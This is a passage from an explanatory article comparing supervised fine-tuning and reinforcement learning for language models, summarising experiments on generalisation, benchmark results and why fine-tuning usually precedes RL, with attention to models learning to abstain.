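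One of the tasks was General Points, a card game where the player combines four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but their values changed in the test. Lin, Sang and colleagues repeated the SFT experiment with 10,000 examples and added Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes onto targets. The 3,981 Sokoban training examples always called the moves up, down, left and right, while the test prompts renamed them 1, 2, 3 and 4. Accuracy under the new instructions typically rose briefly and then fell to nearly zero, except for Qwen2.5-7B on the card game.

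To find the cause, they then ran a version of the test in which the prompt gave the new names for the moves but the scorer accepted only the old ones. The models did almost as well as on the original task, so the models had kept their skill at the puzzle and were ignoring the part of the prompt that had never varied in training.

Lin, Sang and colleagues therefore changed the training data, giving the four moves new random names in every example and stating their meanings in the prompt. Performance on unseen names improved markedly, performance on the trick version collapsed, and results on the original task barely changed. Models trained on answers alone did much worse on harder puzzles with larger grids or five cards, and adding written reasoning to the demonstrations helped considerably. With both changes, SFT matched or beat RL on these tasks.

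The finding about renamed moves is more useful for factual questions because it shows how a model can learn to ignore whatever stays constant across its demonstrations. By analogy, if every demonstration gives a confident answer, the model may learn to ignore whether it knows the answer, though the experiment did not test this.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, attribute some of the reported failures to stopping training too early. They fine-tuned base models on 20,480 maths problems with long solutions written by Qwen3-32B, keeping only solutions with correct answers. After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B was much better at maths but had improved little in some other subjects and got worse at following instructions. Over eight passes, several of these scores dipped, recovered and finished above the base model's. The table gives percentages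 at the end of training for four datasets.

| Training data for Qwen3-14B | AIME 2024 (maths) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | HaluEval (truthfulness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 44.1 | 37.5 | 54.7 |
| Long maths solutions | 66.0 | 63.3 | 55.1 | 72.8 |
| The same, with the long reasoning removed | 17.0 | 48.3 | 40.3 | 70.9 |
| Long solutions to an arithmetic game | 41.7 | 53.0 | 43.8 | 72.3 |
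| NuminaMath, a lower-quality maths set | 14.0 | 38.4 | 20.4 | 62.7 |

Training on solutions to an arithmetic game improved science and programming scores, so the model must have learned something about how to work through a problem. The HaluEval gains in the last column call for more caution. Scores rose by about 16 to 18 points with three quite different training sets, one of them purely arithmetic, and none of the sets can have taught the model the relevant facts. The base model was probably failing partly because it did not respond to the test as intended, which any decent set of demonstrations corrected. The 8B model's results were less uniform, with a gain of only about 6 points when the long reasoning was removed.

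Weaker models gained little or nothing from the same data and mostly learned to write at length. These results compare SFT only with the base model, so they show that SFT can transfer more than Chu and colleagues found, but not whether RL would have transferred even more. They also seem to conflict with Gekhman and colleagues' results, where long training on unknown facts did harm. The difference probably lies in the data. Repetition helps a model absorb a method it can use elsewhere, but repeating an unfamiliar fact can teach it little beyond that fact.

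Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison with RL in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B-Base on maths problems and tested them on five maths benchmarks and twelve others covering subjects such as science and planning. For Qwen2.5-7B, RL raised the average score from 42.7 to 50.9 on the maths benchmarks and from 33.8 to 43.8 on the others. SFT on one correct solution per problem did about as well as RL on the maths benchmarks but worse on the others.

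Hou and colleagues point out that this was not an even contest. RL had used eight rollouts (complete attempts) per problem and SFT only one. They therefore enlarged the SFT data in steps:

- one correct solution for each problem that the model had solved at least once during RL, about 10,000 examples
- as many correct solutions per problem as RL had seen, about 39,000
- as many attempts in total as RL had seen, about 138,000, some 98,000 of them with wrong final answers

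SFT came close to RL on the general tasks with 39,000 examples and matched it with 138,000. Including attempts that reached wrong answers helped, presumably because many of their steps were sound, as in Li and colleagues' experiments with damaged solutions.

Hou and colleagues also compared solutions by Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, with solutions by the RL-trained version of the model they were fine-tuning. The RL-trained model's solutions transferred better, and a mixture did best. Fine-tuning on the full-sized set, with 90% of solutions from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, gave a higher general average than RL itself. A partial explanation is that larger sets include more of the rarer ways to solve a problem. Another language model labelled 138 solution methods in the data, most of them uncommon.

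Some of the general scores seem to measure answer format. The model trained on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam where guessing among ten options would give about 10%. The untrained model scored 9.2% and the RL-trained model 45.7%. A score so far below chance must mean that the scorer could not read most of the answers, so part of RL's apparent advantage on this exam may have come from clearer formatting.

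In the headline result, nine tenths of the best SFT data came from a model that had already been trained with RL. Lin, Sang and colleagues likewise took their written reasoning from a model trained with RL on the same tasks. These experiments show that SFT can pass on what a model learned through RL, sometimes with further gains, but not that a developer could have skipped RL.

Neither side's conclusion applies easily to open factual questions, because a model can seldom answer them by reasoning alone. RL in these studies rewarded correct answers and gave no extra credit for abstaining, so even the version that generalised better would have learned to guess when it could not solve a problem.

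### Why SFT usually comes first

RL can only strengthen what the model already does some of the time. If a base model abstains on 1% of its attempts at a question, a group of eight attempts contains an abstention about 8% of the time, and the other groups contain no abstention to reward. If demonstrations first raise the rate to 20%, about 83% of groups contain one. Likewise, when every attempt at a hard problem fails and gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Lin, Sang and colleagues cite work in which RL without good demonstrations to start from often stalled on difficult tasks that SFT could handle.

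SFT also contributed to the later stages of InstructGPT's training. Most of the answers that contractors ranked came from supervised models. Raters need answers worth comparing, and a base model that responds to a question with more questions gives them little to choose between. The RL reward then included a penalty for diverging from the SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues report that training the largest SFT model took only 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with 60 for the RL stage and 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

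Fine-tuning on demonstrations before reinforcement learning (RL) is convenient but not always necessary. Hou and colleagues successfully ran RL directly on base models, using a prompt that asked for reasoning. Their base models could already solve some of the problems, and a program scored the answers.

RL that starts from an SFT model begins with whatever the demonstrations taught, including a readiness to answer everything. The penalty for moving away from the SFT model doesn't necessarily prevent RL from changing this. If the SFT model abstains on a question 1% of the time and a better policy would abstain 90% of the time, then with a penalty coefficient of β = 0.02, the penalty on each abstention is 0.02 × ln 90, or about 0.09. A reward difference of 0.09 corresponds to raters preferring one answer over the other 52% of the time, so even a mild preference for honest abstention would outweigh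 the penalty. A more serious obstacle is that the SFT model rarely abstains, which leaves few abstentions to score, but a modest number of demonstrations of abstention can fix this.
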